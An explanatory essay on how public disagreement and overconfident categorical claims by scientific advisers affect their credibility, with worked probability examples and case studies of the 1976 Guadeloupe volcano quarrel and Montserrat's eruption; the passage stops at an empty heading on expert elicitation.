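# Public Disagreement and Overconfidence Among Scientific Advisers in Crises: Effects on Their Credibility

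## What is a divergent categorical claim, and how could it cost advisers their credibility?

Governments consult scientists during volcanic unrest, epidemics and earthquakes, and they often have to act before the evidence is complete. The scientists may sit on a standing committee, hold a government post or advise a minister informally. They rarely agree about everything. In ordinary times they argue in meetings and journals over months or years. In an emergency they have only days, and part of the argument takes place on television, as happened when volcanologists contradicted one another over a volcano in Guadeloupe in 1976. Whether such disagreements make officials trust their advisers less is disputed, and it is hard to study because the disagreement, the certainty with which each side speaks and the surrounding politics tend to occur together.

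### The terms

A scientific adviser is a scientist whose judgement a government asks for or acts on, whether or not it appointed them. A categorical claim is a statement that something will or will not happen, or is or is not safe, with no probability or doubt attached, such as "The volcano will not erupt." A graded claim includes a probability, a range or a level of confidence, such as "There is a 20% chance of an eruption this month."

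A public split occurs when advisers contradict one another where officials, the press and the public can hear. If none of them hedges, they are making divergent categorical claims, as when one adviser says that people must leave and another says that they are safe. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), the economist Charles Manski calls such claims "dueling certitudes" and lists them among the ways in which analysts claim more than they know. He also lists "conventional certitude", a prediction that people generally accept as true although it may not be.

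Diemer (1965), in *Some Notes on Probability Forecasting*, told his colleagues at the US Weather Bureau that a categorical forecast of rain is the same as a 100% forecast of rain. If a forecaster's "no rain" is right 95% of the time and "rain" is right 60% of the time, the forecaster is in effect giving every day either a 5% or a 60% chance of rain, and losing any finer distinctions. Some forecasters announce snow at the slightest possibility and others wait for strong evidence, so two who agree on the probability can still issue opposite forecasts. Similarly, in a crisis, two volcanologists who both put the chance of an eruption at 20% might tell reporters "it is dangerous" and "it will not erupt". The public would hear a scientific dispute, although the two scientists differed only in how much risk they would tolerate.

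Advisers still have a reason to make categorical claims. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the public is impatient for solutions and rewards people who offer simple analyses and unequivocal recommendations.

Credibility is how far an audience believes that an adviser is competent and honest. Calibration is how well an adviser's stated confidence matches results. For example, about 70% of the things a well-calibrated adviser calls 70% likely should happen. Overconfidence means stating more certainty than one's record supports. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* measured it by analysing forecasts from 93 experts and 1,459 laypeople. For each of four questions, they gave a range that they thought 75% likely to contain the true figure. A perfectly calibrated person's ranges would contain the true figure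 for three of the four questions on average. The median expert's ranges did so for two, and the median layperson's for none. The experts were overconfident but still far more reliable than the laypeople.

### Trusting, following and citing

An official can trust an adviser, follow the adviser's recommendation or cite the adviser in public, and any of these can happen without the others. A minister may think a volcanologist is honest and competent but still refuse to order an evacuation because of the cost. Another may follow the advice of a scientist they distrust because ignoring it would look reckless if disaster struck. A minister may also quote a study that played no part in the decision. *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (National Research Council, 2012) draws on a typology by the sociologist Carol Weiss that separates such cases. Officials use research instrumentally when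 they apply it directly to a decision, conceptually when it changes how they think about a problem, and tactically when they use it for strategic or symbolic purposes.

In laboratory experiments, people's ratings of an adviser only partly predicted how far they followed the advice. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. Each participant received estimates from one fictional adviser, who was either confident (95% sure on average) or diffident (30%), and either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. At the end, participants rated the adviser on qualities such as competence and reliability. These ratings correlated at 0.44 with how far participants had moved towards the advice, and at only 0.20 in a second experiment with 377 people. In the first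 experiment, the advisers' confidence affected their ratings but made no significant difference to how far participants followed them. A poll that finds trust in scientists falling is therefore weak evidence that officials have stopped acting on advice, and a government that ignores its advisers may still believe them.

### Four routes to lost credibility

Divergent categorical claims are contradictory answers that advisers each state as certain. They could damage credibility in four ways. The answers cannot both be right, so a listener who cannot tell which is wrong has grounds to doubt both. Events may later refute one side. Listeners may also attribute the disagreement to bias or self-interest. Finally, officials who find an expert on each side may feel free to pick the one they like.

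### Contradictory answers

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the standard account of the listener's difficulty in *Experts* (2001). In his "novice/2-expert problem", a layperson hears two putative experts contradict each other and doesn't know enough to tell who is right. The layperson may have some initial reason to believe each expert, but cannot be justified in believing both.

An invented example shows roughly how much trust the listener should withdraw. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in which a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and no more accurate than a coin flip. The example adapts this model by making a reliable adviser right 95% of the time instead of always. An official thinks each of two advisers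 is 80% likely to be reliable, has no prior view on a yes-or-no question, and assumes that the advisers work independently.

Each adviser is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. They contradict each other when exactly one is right, which has probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 0.24. The probability that they contradict each other and that a given one of them is reliable is 0.8 × (0.95 × 0.14 + 0.05 × 0.86), or about 0.14. Dividing the second figure by the first (0.1408 by 0.2408, before rounding) shows that the official's trust in that adviser falls from 80% to about 58% before anyone knows which of them is right. Had they agreed, trust in each would have risen to about 87%.

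The same thing happens in other versions of the puzzle. *Intensional Cyberforensics* (2013) quotes an example from Glenn Shafer in which two witnesses, each 90% likely to be reliable, disagree over whether a tree limb fell on a car, and belief in each drops to 9/19, or 47%. The drop is steeper because Shafer assumes that a reliable witness never makes a mistake. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) covers the case where witnesses agree, and each becomes more believable than they were alone.

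The result assumes that advisers judge independently and give yes-or-no answers. Advisers who trained together and read the same instruments are not independent, so their agreement should add less to their credibility. Two advisers who put the chance of an eruption at 30% and 60% disagree, but neither has claimed anything that the other's figure rules out, so an official has much less reason to conclude that one of them is guessing.

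### After the event

Once the volcano erupts or goes quiet, the official in the example learns which adviser was right. Trust in that adviser rises to 88%, and trust in the other falls to 29%. Average trust in the two stays at 58%, so the outcome does not lower it further. Advisers who agree end up with more trust on average than advisers who disagree. If they were right, trust in both is 88%, but if they were wrong, it is 29% for both, and the official has no trusted adviser left.

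One error is false reassurance, which means telling people they are safe when the evidence does not show it. A disaster makes this error obvious. Another error is a false alarm, a warning or evacuation after which the feared event does not happen.

Confident people lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong. In two experiments on testimony, *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) found that an error hurt a confident witness's credibility more than an unsure witness's. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that participants choosing between two opposing witnesses to a car accident relied on calibration, and that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed. Sah and colleagues found a similar pattern in the weight-guessing task. Confident advisers who were wrong scored 2.23 out of 5 for credibility, compared with 2.84 for unsure advisers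 who were wrong. Confident advisers who were right scored highest, at 4.00.

But all of this depends on the listener finding out whether the adviser was right. In the second weight-guessing experiment, some participants never did. They rated the confident advisers higher and moved 93% of the way towards their advice, against 60% for the diffident ones. Other participants could give up a lottery ticket to get feedback. Of those with a diffident adviser, 53% did so at least once, compared with only 35% of those with a confident adviser, so confidence also discouraged checking. Even when people get feedback, they do not always use it well. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people worked with seven artificial advisers and saw the right answer after every trial. They adjusted to each adviser's accuracy and calibration,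 but did not apply what they had learned consistently from one trial to the next, even when the researchers described each adviser to them.

These tasks had dozens of quick answers, or involved testimony that somebody could check. A volcanic crisis has one outcome, sometimes known only after months, and if no eruption follows an evacuation, that does not prove there was no danger. Nor can a single outcome show that an adviser who said 20% was wrong, which protects vague forecasters as much as honest ones.

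Over many forecasts a score can do what a single event cannot. The usual one comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier: Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed taking the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and averaging over all forecasts. In the form now common, zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added up the errors on both outcomes, rain and no rain, so the original scale runs to 2.)

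Two advisers might put the chance of an eruption at 95% and 5%. If the volcano erupts, they score (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025. If it does not, they swap scores. Either way their average is 0.4525, whereas two advisers who both say 50% score 0.25 whatever happens. In general, two advisers at an equal distance *d* on either side of 50% average 0.25 + *d*², so they become a worse source of advice as they move towards certainty in opposite directions. An official who could tell in advance which adviser to believe would get the score of 0.0025, but one who cannot tell, like Goldman's novice, can expect only the average.

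Advisers cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating. In Diemer's example, a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 30% but announces 40%. If it rains on 30 of 100 such days, the forecaster scores 0.22, which is worse than the 0.21 that an honest forecast would have earned. Brier warned that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Understating confidence does not improve the expected score either. Somebody who always says 50% will score 0.25 and help no one, and an adviser who has good grounds for 95% should say 95%.

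### Bias and self-interest

Collins and colleagues gave people likely and unlikely claims, for instance that plenty to drink, or valium, is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. An unexpected claim lowered people's belief in the speaker's reliability, and an expected one raised it. This is a sensible way to judge speakers, but it has an uncomfortable effect when advisers disagree in public. If the official in the example of the two contradictory advisers already leans 70% towards "no eruption", trust in the adviser who shares that view falls only from 80% to 70%, while trust in the other falls to 47%. The advisers are equally qualified and equally certain, so the difference comes from the official's prior opinion.

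So far, the worst an official can think of an adviser is that they are guessing, but an official may also distrust the adviser's motives. In a rival model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, which Collins and colleagues discuss alongside that of Bovens and Hartmann, a source can be "anti-reliable", so that listeners take its claims as evidence for the opposite. The example is a used-car dealer who praises one vehicle over another. An adviser seen this way cannot recover by sounding more certain. Simulated communities that follow this model typically split into camps with increasingly extreme views.

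A recent dispute, though not an emergency, shows how the suspicion takes hold. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy released a report by five climate scientists with reputations as contrarians. In September, in response to a federal plan to withdraw the legal basis for climate regulation, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine released a report by sixteen mainstream researchers. It cited no contrarian work and barely mentioned the Department's report. In *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, Manski (2026) describes the two reports as dueling certitudes and accuses both of "conflating science and advocacy", which means choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion. His only evidence for the second charge is who sat on each panel. Treating the reports alike is open to objection, since one panel represented the bulk of climate research and the other a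 small minority. But a listener who cannot judge the science sees two groups whose answers were predictable from their membership.

Graded language did not solve the problem. As Manski notes, the Department's report gave more numerical measures of uncertainty than the Academies' report, but it still ended with the unqualified statement that US policy would have "undetectably small" direct effects on the global climate.

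### Picking an adviser

The Energy Secretary commissioned the first of those reports, and an official who chooses authors with well-known views largely determines the advice. This is easier when scientists disagree publicly, because officials can find a credentialed scientist to support each policy. Public disagreement also lets officials present a decision about costs and values as deference to science.

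How much room a split among advisers leaves decision-makers depends on the probabilities and costs involved. Suppose protective action costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* if the feared event occurs. If the event has probability *p*, waiting costs *pL* on average, so acting is cheaper on average whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. This is the cost-loss rule. If an evacuation would cost 5 million and avert a loss of 100 million, the threshold is a 5% probability.

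At that threshold, the official should act whether an adviser puts the chance at 30% or 60%. The scientific disagreement may be large, but it doesn't affect the decision. If one adviser says 1% and another says 99%, the decision depends on which one the official believes, unless the official weighs the two estimates together. An official who gave the alarmed adviser even a 5% chance of being right would arrive at a probability of about 6%, and should evacuate. But people who hear "it will" and "it will not" seldom average the two.

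Advisers who give probabilities can also end up on opposite sides of a threshold. If the threshold were 40%, the advisers at 30% and 60% would recommend different things. But this happens only when the threshold lies between their estimates, whereas "it will" and "it will not" amount to 100% and 0% and fall on opposite sides of every threshold.

Weather services have evidence that graded forecasts support better decisions. ECMWF, the European centre for medium-range forecasting, compared decisions based on its single high-resolution forecast with those based on its ensemble, a set of parallel forecasts that yields probabilities. The ensemble was more valuable at every ratio of cost to loss. Diemer also saw this as a matter of responsibility, because users have different needs and making their operational decisions is not the forecaster's job.

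Advisers may or may not disagree in public, and may or may not speak in categorical terms. There are well-known cases of all four combinations. The table sorts the cases by what the audience heard, which may differ from what the scientists said among themselves.

| | Mostly categorical claims | Mostly graded claims |
|---|---|---|
| **Public split** | Guadeloupe, 1976; several COVID-19 disputes | AI experts' differing probabilities of catastrophe |
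| **United in public** | The US swine flu programme, 1976; the reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake in Italy, 2009 | Montserrat's volcano from the 1990s, where scientists pooled their probabilities |

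## What happened when volcanologists contradicted one another in Guadeloupe in 1976?

La Soufrière is a volcano on Guadeloupe, a French overseas department in the Caribbean. In 1976 about 75,000 people lived around it, and French volcanologists disagreed in public over whether a deadly eruption was imminent. The authorities evacuated the area for three and a half months, but the eruption they feared never came.

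### Steam or magma

In a magmatic eruption, molten rock reaches the surface. The magma of these islands is thick and traps gas, so it can explode or pile up into an unstable dome. An explosion or a dome collapse can send a *nuée ardente*, an avalanche of hot gas and rock fragments, down the slopes. In 1902, one from Mont Pelée, on nearby Martinique, destroyed the town of Saint-Pierre and killed about 28,000 people.

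In a phreatic eruption, the magma stays underground. Its heat and gas turn groundwater into steam, which bursts out with mud, ash and blocks of old rock. Most phreatic eruptions are small, and the four known ones at La Soufrière before 1976 had done little harm. But steam explosions can also be the first stage of a more dangerous eruption in which magma reaches the surface. Magma first erupted 53 days after the steam explosions began at Mount St Helens in 1980, and 67 days after they began at Pinatubo in 1991.

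The ash is a clue to which kind of eruption is under way. Some of the magma that explodes into the air cools too fast to form crystals and freezes into glass. Hot water and acid gases inside a volcano gradually turn old glass into clay. Fresh glass in the ash would therefore have suggested that new magma was close to the surface.

### From the first earthquakes to the July reassurance

The sociologist Bernadette de Vanssay (1979), in *Les événements de 1976 en Guadeloupe*, compiled a day-by-day chronology from newspapers, recordings and interviews. In July 1975, the local observatory began recording an unusual number of small earthquakes. On the night of 24 March 1976 there were about 200, a dozen of which were strong enough to feel, and some 200 people left the area for good. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcanology service of the Institut de Physique du Globe (IPG), the Paris institute responsible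 for the observatory, flew in and said the danger was neither imminent nor certain. He also complained that the observatory lacked the staff and equipment to monitor the volcano properly.

On 8 July a steam explosion covered the town of Saint-Claude in ash. About 25,000 people fled, although the prefect, Jean-Claude Aurousseau, who represented the French state on the island, had not ordered an evacuation. Tazieff came back on 13 July and told the press that people should not have fled, and that the volcano, by its nature, could not produce a nuée ardente. Most of those who had fled were home by 22 July.

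Tazieff gave officials a more careful assessment in writing than he gave the public. In IPG's *Rapport de la mission volcanologique au volcan de la Soufrière* (1976), dated 23 July, he put the probability of an eruption within several days at almost nil. He thought an eruption would take at least two days to reach its peak, so people could count on about a week of calm, renewed each day as long as nothing changed. The ash contained only old material, the gas had been no hotter than boiling water, and the water from the vents had become much less acidic in four days. He also noted that the earthquakes continued, that the vents gave off a lot of sulphurous gas, and that mudflows were possible. He described his public stance as "categorical" and defended it as a way to keep the evacuation short.

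Ash fell again on 24 July, and two days later the observatory counted 257 earthquakes. When the prefect called him, Tazieff said the volcano was only repeating itself. He advised the prefect to call John Tomblin, of the volcano laboratory in Trinidad, if anything new happened, and then left for an expedition to Ecuador.

### The night of 14 August

On 12 August the experts on the island received an analysis suggesting that the ash from 8 July contained fresh glass, although Tazieff had concluded three weeks earlier that it held no fresh lava. The prefect asked Paris for help, and a team led by the volcanologist Robert Brousse arrived the next day. Brousse thought the volcano had entered a magmatic phase, but the team's chemists saw no change in the gases. According to Devès, Ribémont and Komorowski (2021), in *Le politiste face aux volcans*, the scientists agreed on 14 August that the situation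 was serious but not immediately dangerous.

The volcano was fairly calm that day. At seven the next morning, Brousse called the team and the prefect together and told them that, after thinking hard overnight, he found the new ash very similar to his records of the ash that came before the 1902 disaster. Less than two hours later, the prefect announced on the radio that he was evacuating the whole area. Brousse told listeners that magma seemed to have been rising for a year, and that "we are heading for catastrophe". By ten that night the area was empty, and about 73,000 people had left in all.

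### The quarrel

Tazieff returned on 29 August. He accepted the decision to evacuate but told reporters that there was no immediate danger. The IPG's new director, the geochemist Claude Allègre, had arrived the day before to counter whatever Tazieff might say. They climbed the volcano together on 30 August, and flying stones from an explosion injured several of the party. Tazieff repeated from hospital that he saw no immediate danger, and the next day he told a television interviewer that his diagnosis was the only valid one. Meanwhile, the scientists on the island reported that ash from 30 August was 87% magmatic glass.

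The magazine *Paris Match* joked that the volcanologists' little war was making as much noise as the volcano. Later, in early September, Allègre gave the government an alarming report on the volcano, and Tazieff accused him on the radio of "intellectual terrorism".

On 16 September the scientists received an analysis from Los Alamos, the American national laboratory, that undermined the main evidence for alarm because it mentioned no magmatic glass. De Vanssay quotes notes from a closed meeting three days later, in which Allègre reportedly said "we were wrong" and asked that nobody publish without his permission. The news did not reach the public, and an official bulletin on 22 September still reported fragments of glass in that morning's ash. The IPG forced Tazieff out at the end of the month, and on 6 October he wrote in *Le Monde* that the reported glass was imaginary.

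The prefect asked for an outside opinion, and an international committee met in Paris from 15 to 18 November. According to Beauducel and Besson (2008), in *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)*, the committee considered both the phreatic and the magmatic explanation possible but suggested that people go home. Devès and colleagues report that it favoured the phreatic explanation but accepted that the data available in mid-August could not rule out magma. Residents officially began returning on 1 December. With people living below it again, the volcano produced ten more steam explosions by March 1977, including one of its strongest.

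Nobody died in the eruption, but the evacuation was very expensive. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, put the cost at 60% of Guadeloupe's "total annual per capita Gross Domestic Product", excluding uninsured belongings and grazing livestock. They do not specify which people this per-person figure covers. The evacuation cost 60% of a year's output if it covers everyone on the island, but nearer 13% if it covers only the evacuees, who were somewhat less than a quarter of the population.

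### What the evidence supported

In 2014 Thea Hincks and colleagues, including Komorowski, published an estimate of what a well-organised group of scientists could have concluded from the 1976 data. They built a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that links hidden states of the volcano, such as rising magma, to visible signs, such as earthquakes. They used structured expert elicitation to get a probability for each link from volcanologists. For 31 August 1976, during the dispute, the network gave a probability of about 0.5 for no eruption and about 0.4 for a magmatic one, which supported neither Brousse's prediction of catastrophe nor Tazieff's confidence.

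The elicitation also shows how much the glass should have mattered. *A Bayesian Belief Network for a retrospective analysis*, the facilitator's notes on the session, records the answers of seven experts who met in Bristol in 2007. Their pooled median probability of finding fresh glass was 79% if magma was rising and 16% if it was not. If an official thought rising magma was as likely as not, a report of fresh glass should have raised that probability to 0.79 / (0.79 + 0.16), or about 83%, and a report of no fresh glass should have lowered it to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.84), or 20%. The correction from Los Alamos was therefore very important, but it did not prove that the magma was not rising.

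The experts were also very unsure of these figures. They put the first between 30% and 98% and the second between almost zero and 49%, so the glass might have had no value as evidence. They knew in 2007 that no magmatic eruption had followed, which may have affected their answers.

Tazieff was right about the outcome, but one crisis cannot show that he was the better forecaster, and some of his reasons look weaker now. He argued that the volcano had no violent eruption on record, but geologists later found evidence of a magmatic one in about 1535. He also pointed out that earthquake crises in the Caribbean, as on Montserrat, had ended without eruptions, but Montserrat's volcano began a long magmatic eruption in 1995. Beauducel and Besson list these points alongside later work suggesting that magma rose beneath La Soufrière in 1976 and stalled underground. The July data supported his forecast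 of a quiet week or so, but not his statement that the volcano could not produce a nuée ardente, which was false reassurance even though nobody died.

Komorowski and colleagues think the probabilities would have supported evacuating. Under the cost-loss rule, a 40% chance of losing thousands of lives justifies even very expensive protection. The harder decision was when to send people home, because each extra week added to the cost.

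### Two ideas of an expert's duty

Tazieff and Allègre set out their positions in the magazine *La Recherche* in December 1976. Devès and colleagues argue that the two men disagreed about more than the volcano and their own standing.

Tazieff compared volcanology to medicine. He argued that because measurements are always incomplete, a volcanologist has to rely on field experience and judgement, and must be willing to give a verdict. He wrote that he had knowingly taken a risk by not advising evacuation, and that such risks were part of the job. Allègre thought that scientists should give the authorities all the necessary information and let them decide on evacuation and return, because those decisions also involve economic, psychological and political considerations.

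Allègre's division of labour is easier to defend, since the inhabitants had not agreed to let Tazieff take risks for them. It also suits graded claims, because an official who has to weigh the consequences needs to know how likely the danger is. But Allègre's side did not keep to it. The IPG's experts argued that the population could not be exposed to a serious risk when the science was so uncertain. That is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which Allègre himself thought the prefect should make. If the notes of the September meeting are accurate, Allègre also held back the most important information he had.

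Tazieff's position also has some merit. A prefect who hears that magma may be rising will ask whether to evacuate, and a scientist who refuses to answer may only leave him guessing. An adviser could give both a recommendation and the probability it is based on, so that officials could still use the probability if they rejected the recommendation.

### Did the quarrel destroy trust?

Beauducel, who directed the observatory from 2001 to 2007, and Besson list the discrediting of scientists among the consequences of the conflict. They wrote in 2008 that regaining the population's confidence was still one of the observatory's priorities. Komorowski and colleagues also describe a lasting distrust of science. These are the impressions of people who know the island well, not measurements of public trust.

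In 1978, De Vanssay distributed 600 questionnaires to people the authorities had evacuated and received 400 usable responses. She asked whom they would trust to keep them informed about the volcano, and they could choose more than one answer.

| Source of information | Would trust it |
|---|---|
| Scientists | 74% |
| Radio or television | 37% |
| People they considered well informed | 35% |
| Newspapers | 19% |

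Only 13% said they would not trust scientists, while 30% said they would not trust newspapers. Some people named particular scientists. One mother trusted Tazieff and Michel Feuillard, who ran the local observatory, but not Brousse. Another person trusted scientists, "but not Mr Allègre". Tazieff was the favourite, and some evacuees had decided to name a baby after him. Trust had moved from the scientists who seemed to have been wrong to the one who seemed to have been right, as in the earlier worked example. De Vanssay concluded that the image of scientists in general had not suffered much.

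Nobody had asked the survey's question before 1976, so trust in scientists may have fallen to 74% from a higher level. Trusting scientists for information is also different from leaving home on their advice. Between 70% and 78% of respondents, depending on where they lived, said they would leave if the authorities ordered it. But 40% in Saint-Claude, the town nearest the volcano, said they would leave only if forced (respondents could give both answers). De Vanssay took this as a sign that people had lost confidence in the local authorities responsible for warnings, though she expected many of them to leave if the volcano looked dangerous enough.

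Several other things could have caused that loss of confidence, the first being the length of the evacuation. For nearly three weeks after 15 August, almost everybody supported the prefect's decisions. The mood changed after 3 September, when the authorities extended the evacuation by a month, just as the quarrel was becoming public. Families slept ten or twelve to a room, schools taught in shifts, and the host communities grew hostile. In October the prefecture asked 708 heads of family in the shelters what they wanted. They split almost evenly between going home at once, staying where they were and settling somewhere new. Their answers depended mainly on how far they lived from the volcano, the quality of their lodging, their work and their children's schooling. The officials did not ask about the scientists. Many evacuees said that the prefect had told them to leave, so they would wait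 for him to tell them to return.

Some of the suspicion predated the quarrel, and the colonial setting contributed to it. The authorities already planned to move the banana port from Basse-Terre, the administrative capital, to Pointe-à-Pitre, the commercial capital. As early as March 1976, people feared that the state would use the volcano as an excuse to stop investing in their region. The prefecture controlled the official bulletins, and evacuees commonly said that the prefecture was hiding something. In November the head of a local association complained that people believed anything a visitor from mainland France told them, and said that the islanders should control their own volcano. An evacuation ordered on the advice of scientists from Paris would probably have caused resentment even if those scientists had all agreed.

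The third influence was the French president's demand for zero deaths, which Beauducel and Besson date to April 1976. It amounts to setting the threshold in the cost-loss rule at zero, so that any chance of a deadly eruption justifies keeping people away, whatever the evacuation costs. No honest volcanologist could have put the chance at zero while the earthquakes continued. Officials therefore needed somebody to certify that the volcano was safe, and an estimate of how likely a deadly eruption was would not have been enough.

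The quarrel's clearest effect was on the evacuees' return. It did not cause the evacuation, since Tazieff was abroad on 15 August. De Vanssay found that the public dispute, and then the news about the glass, made the evacuees less sure that it was safe to go home. In October some 6,500 people signed a petition asking for Tazieff to come back. By mid-November only 15% to 20% of the people allowed back had gone home.

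Officials kept consulting scientists, but the dispute led them to seek more authoritative ones. In August the prefect had acted on Brousse's diagnosis within hours. At the end of September he began to reopen areas as a "calculated risk", while admitting that the volcano had not really improved. On 9 October he said that nobody knew for certain what would happen and that he would wait for the international experts. The government ended the evacuation immediately after their committee met. In December Olivier Stirn, the minister for the overseas departments, put the risk of a new crisis at one in a hundred. He also blamed the earlier advisers, reminding radio listeners that scientists had told the prefect to evacuate.

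### St Vincent, 1979

In *Volcanologists, Journalists, and the Concerned Local Public* (1984), the American volcanologist Richard Fiske, a member of the international committee, compared the Guadeloupe crisis with the explosive eruption of the Soufrière volcano on St Vincent in April 1979. Some 20,000 people left the area around the St Vincent volcano, and nobody died. Journalists in Guadeloupe had carried the scientists' arguments to a frightened public, whereas the scientists on St Vincent worked together and kept their differences largely to themselves, so officials and residents heard one assessment. Fiske's comparison became a standard argument for discretion, and the volcanologists' later guidelines, *Professional conduct of scientists during volcanic crises*, list public disputes among the things that can distract from protecting people.

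But the two crises differed in more than the scientists' behaviour. St Vincent's volcano produced its magmatic eruption about a day after the earthquakes became strong, which justified the evacuation almost at once. Even if the scientists there had contradicted one another on television, the eruption would have settled the question within a day or so, whereas the argument in Guadeloupe went on for months because no eruption settled it. The scientists on St Vincent also had the example of Guadeloupe to learn from, and much of the advice came from the regional laboratory in Trinidad, which did not face the suspicion that islanders in Guadeloupe had of Paris.

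## How did Montserrat's scientists handle disagreement, and did officials trust them?

Montserrat is a British territory in the Caribbean. Its volcano, the Soufrière Hills, began erupting in July 1995, when about 12,000 people lived on the island, and continued in episodes until 2010. The scientists who came to advise disagreed at first, much as French scientists had on Guadeloupe in 1976. But they kept most of the argument away from the press, and within weeks they began to combine their opinions into probabilities. By 2003 most officials trusted them. It is hard to tell how much of that trust came from the way they handled disagreement, because this volcano, unlike Guadeloupe's, produced the eruption that scientists had feared.

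### A volcano that officials had forgotten

Mahony, Barclay and colleagues (2025), in *Science in a crisis*, traced the island's earlier alarms through archives. Earthquakes shook Montserrat for several years in the 1930s. In 1935 London announced that an eruption was too unlikely to justify alarm, since no crater had survived on the island. A resident, T. Savage English, believed he had found one, and a geologist the Royal Society sent in 1936 agreed. When hundreds more earthquakes struck in 1966 and 1967, scientists from the Seismic Research Unit in Trinidad came to monitor them, but the island's Administrator ordered them not to discuss their work with local people. In 1990 the local government stopped funding the unit.

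When the eruption began, Britain's governor, the chief minister of the elected local government, and the chief of police all said they had not known the island was volcanic. A 1987 report had described the danger from the volcano, which was less than four kilometres from the capital, Plymouth. A week into the crisis, the governor cabled London, astonished that nobody had followed the report's recommendations. Officials therefore started without a plan and with little idea of which scientists to believe.

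### Fraught beginnings, 1995 and 1996

Scientists from Trinidad and the United States arrived first, and British scientists soon joined them. Mahony and colleagues describe relations between the groups as "fraught". The groups' advice to the governor and to several departments in London ranged from the view that the volcano would become dormant again to the view that the whole island might have to be evacuated. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Volcanoes* (1996) that a US Geological Survey team advised the authorities to evacuate Plymouth, while the Trinidad scientist in charge of the monitoring was at first doubtful.

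By late August 1995 the authorities had moved two-thirds of the population to the north of the island or off it. Some scientists put the chance of a major eruption at 70% to 80%, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Uncertainty Pervades Montserrat as Volcano Threatens*. The article gives no period for that forecast, so its accuracy can't be checked. The scientists had agreed that only the local authorities would make public statements. On the day the newspaper reported these odds, local officials suggested that people might go home within two days if nothing happened. This worried the scientists, because other volcanoes had gone quiet just before catastrophic eruptions.

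The big explosion did not come that August. The authorities evacuated the capital three times, the last in April 1996. Over the following weeks, some residents began sneaking back, and in mid-July the authorities partly lifted the evacuation. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the chief minister, Reuben Meade, said the scientists had revised their view and considered the volcano's explosive potential "minimal". The volcano exploded on 17 September. Scientists later used that eruption as a reference for modelling larger ones.

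Meade's statement shows the problem with leaving all public communication to officials. The scientists had been estimating probabilities for the volcano's behaviour for almost a year, but the public heard only a single adjective from a politician. Islanders could not check whether the scientists had given him a low probability or a flat assurance, and would reasonably have concluded that the scientists had made a mistake.

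### Nineteen deaths and the argument about the north

On 25 June 1997, part of the lava dome, the mound of thick lava growing on top of the volcano, collapsed. It sent a pyroclastic flow (also called a nuée ardente) down the slopes and killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone. The scientists had expected a large collapse, and the tilt of the ground and the pattern of earthquakes had changed abruptly four days earlier.

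People were still in danger partly for reasons that had little to do with the science. The *Irish Times* reported that August that several hundred evacuees had spent two years in windowless tents meant for a week, and that some shelters had one toilet for every 50 people. Some islanders had never left the danger area because they feared those conditions. The newspaper also blamed inconsistent advice from the government and the volcanologists. In the village of Cork Hill, the flow passed within yards of a school full of children, and the government took two more days to move the residents out. Nine months earlier Willy Aspinall, then the chief scientist, had hinted at a public meeting that the authorities had nowhere to house them.

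By August the volcano was exploding about every 12 hours, and the argument had shifted to whether the remaining 4,000 or 5,000 people were safe in the north of the island. Bill McGuire, a volcanologist at University College London who had helped to revise the hazard maps the year before, made eight television appearances in about a week. In his *Don's Diary* for *Times Higher Education* (1997), he wrote that "even under the most extreme scenario, the north of the island is safe", and called this the scientific consensus. He concluded that Britain could spend its money on decent housing there instead of on helping people to leave. Meanwhile, the *Irish Times* found experts who would not rule out a small chance of one huge eruption, and the new chief minister, Bertrand Osborne, reluctantly admitted there were plans to evacuate the whole island.

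Both statements would have been honest if the chance of disaster was one in many thousands, even though they sound contradictory. The public could not tell whether the scientists disagreed about the volcano or only about wording.

That December, a Risk Assessment Panel appointed by the British government replaced the words with numbers. It divided the island into areas and estimated the chance that the volcano would kill a person living in each one within a year.

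| Area | Residents | Yearly chance of being killed by the volcano |
|---|---|---|
| Area 4 (the closest to the volcano with residents) | 134 | 1 in 450 |
| Area 3 | 619 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Area 2 | 2,248 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Area 1 (the far north) | 1,088 | 1 in 200,000 |

For comparison, the panel listed the yearly risk of dying on Britain's roads as 1 in 8,000, so McGuire's "safe" was a fair description of the far north. The panel also calculated that, if nobody moved, the volcano had a 9% to 13% chance of killing at least one person in the next six months. Moving the 134 people out of Area 4 would cut this to less than 0.5%, and moving everybody to the far north would cut it to between 0.12% and 0.15%. An official who read this could see that moving only the people in Area 4 would achieve nearly all of the benefit.

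Aspinall and Wadge (2015) report in *Risk assessment case history* that the panel repeated the exercise whenever the volcano's behaviour changed significantly. In 2003 a standing Scientific Advisory Committee took over and usually met every six months. The observatory on the island gave day-to-day advice, while the committee looked further ahead. The committee kept the same method throughout so that a change in the estimated risk would not simply reflect a change of technique.

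### How structured expert elicitation works

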